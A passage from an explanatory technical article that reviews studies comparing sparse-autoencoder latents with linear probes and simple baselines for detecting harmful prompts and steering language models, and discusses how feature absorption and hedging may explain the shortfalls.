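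In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test closer to a practical use of such detectors. They tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data.

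A linear probe on the activations scored an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts, where AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar test prompts, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

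Some apparent advantages of SAEs came from weak baselines. A probe that uses the average or maximum of SAE latents over all the tokens in a text can beat a probe on the last token alone, but it also draws on more of the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that most of the advantage disappeared when ordinary probes could also use every token. In a blog post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly vanished once they found a strong baseline.

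Good probing scores don't establish that an SAE has learned the right latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with baselines whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values. In probing with five latents, these baselines scored only 3–8% lower.

### Steering against prompts and simple directions

*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for steering. The model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards a concept such as baseball, and GPT-4o mini rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. SAEs did worse than a set of simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked far better than steering with an SAE.

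Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that much of this poor result came from the labels on the latents. *AxBench* used labels that a language model had written from example texts. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to tags users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the SAEs then came close to *AxBench*'s score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights. The SAEs still did worse than prompting.

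This test is more favourable to SAEs because it starts from latents that already match a tag well, while a user usually starts from a concept that may have no such latent. The tags may also be easier concepts, since prompting improved with them too. But the SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, so easier tags can't fully explain the SAEs' improvement.

Jørgensen and Hansen scored matches using an F1 score adjusted as if only one post in 1,000 had the tag, so even a low rate of false positives greatly reduces the score. A latent that misses half the tagged posts but never fires on others would score 0.67, while one that fires on every tagged post and 1% of the others would score about 0.17. Their selection could therefore accept latents that miss many tagged posts. If such latents steer well, that would fit the expectation that absorption harms detection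 more than steering, although Jørgensen and Hansen didn't measure absorption.

In another 2026 benchmark, CLaS-Bench, the task is to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A simple baseline steers along the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of texts. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this baseline scored 84.5, while the same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. The two results come from different layers, 20 and 25, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

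### New combinations of known concepts

If an SAE represents each concept separately, a familiar concept should still be recognisable in an unfamiliar combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tested this on synthetic data with more features than dimensions. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during the test. A classifier had to tell from the latents whether feature 1's strength was above 0.5.

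FISTA, an algorithm that computes the sparse activations separately for each input, reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations when it had the true feature directions, so the task was solvable. This held for data with 50 to 10,000 features. SAEs did much worse, and more training data didn't close the gap.

To find out which part of the SAE was at fault, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary (its decoder directions) and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This brought no consistent improvement. The decoder directions had the right lengths but often pointed the wrong way. Their average cosine similarity to the true features ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the type of SAE. The researchers conclude that the main cause is the learned dictionary, not the inference step. In an appendix, they still attribute part of the gap to the encoder, but swapping the encoder is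 the more direct test.

Hedging is a plausible reason for the wrong directions, but the paper didn't test for it. In the training data, feature 1 never occurs with half of the other features, and correlations like this cause latents to mix features. About 90% of the latents in the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs also fired on each input, so some of the damage may come from an L0 that was far too high.

Absorption can't be the direct cause, because the data contained no parent and child features. But better inference wouldn't repair absorption. If the dictionary contains only $f_p$ and $(f_p+f_c)/\sqrt{2}$, the only way to reconstruct an input with both features at strength 1 exactly is to use the second latent alone, so FISTA would leave the parent's latent off, just as the SAE's encoder does.

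A better dictionary is hard to learn when there are many features. With up to 500 features, an older method that alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates reached 92% accuracy on the new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. But with 5,000 features, the directions it learned had an average similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones.

On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the same method averaged 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a probe on the activations. None of these tasks had held-out combinations, so the results show that the method can work on a language model but not that it handles new combinations there.

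### How much absorption and hedging explain

None of these studies measured what share of the SAEs' shortfall comes from absorption or hedging. They did measure some other causes:

- **Information missing from the reconstruction.** Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations. On the new prompts these scored 0.048 lower than probes on the originals. Absorption moves information between latents and mostly leaves their sum intact, so it is unlikely to explain this loss.
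- **Unsuitable training data.** Further training on chat data closed about half the gap in the same study.
- **Irrelevant latents in the probe.** Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On two of three tasks with shifted test data, keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUC, by 0.024 and 0.052. They concluded that the third task needed all eight.

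In SynthSAEBench, every feature is a linear direction by construction, yet the best SAEs still did worse than linear probes, so nonlinear features can't explain the gap in this benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute it to the SAEs' design and training, including hedging. Stronger correlations between features lowered F1 only slightly. More variation in how strongly features activate lowered F1 for every type of SAE, because weak activations are hard to distinguish from overlap with other features.

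Absorption remains a likely cause of poor performance in detectors built on a single latent. It is a weaker explanation for probes that use 128 latents, which can include many of the absorbing ones. Among SAEs with less absorption, Matryoshka SAEs did better than ordinary SAEs at sparse probing, but OrtSAEs did not. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE width mattered little, but this is also inconclusive because widening an SAE tends to increase absorption and reduce hedging, and the two effects could cancel.

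A more direct test would be to collect the examples that an ordinary probe classifies correctly but an SAE probe gets wrong, then measure how much the latents outside the SAE probe contribute along the concept's direction on each example. A large contribution would suggest absorption or splitting, while a small one would suggest that the SAE has lost the information.

### Where SAEs remain useful

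An analyst who knows about absorption can read several latents together. In the weapons example, adding the latents for "rifle" and "pistol" raises recall from 50% to 85% if those latents fire only on their own words. This works best when a few common children cause most of the misses. If 100 rare words each account for 0.5% of the mentions, recovering all those mentions takes 100 more latents.

Labelled examples are the most reliable way to find such gaps, but anyone who has them can also train an ordinary probe. For a concept chosen in advance, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with that probe for classification and with directions taken directly from the activations for steering. They see a stronger case for an SAE when researchers want to explore a model without a fixed target or reuse one set of latents for many questions.

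Smith and colleagues found this kind of exploration helpful in their project. When they looked for latents that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main tests, which probably helped the linear probes too.

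Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results without an SAE, by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. But absorption does little harm when an SAE is used to look for such flaws, because the analyst needs only a clue to check in the data, not a complete list of cases. A latent that missed half of the question marks would still have revealed the difference between the two sets.
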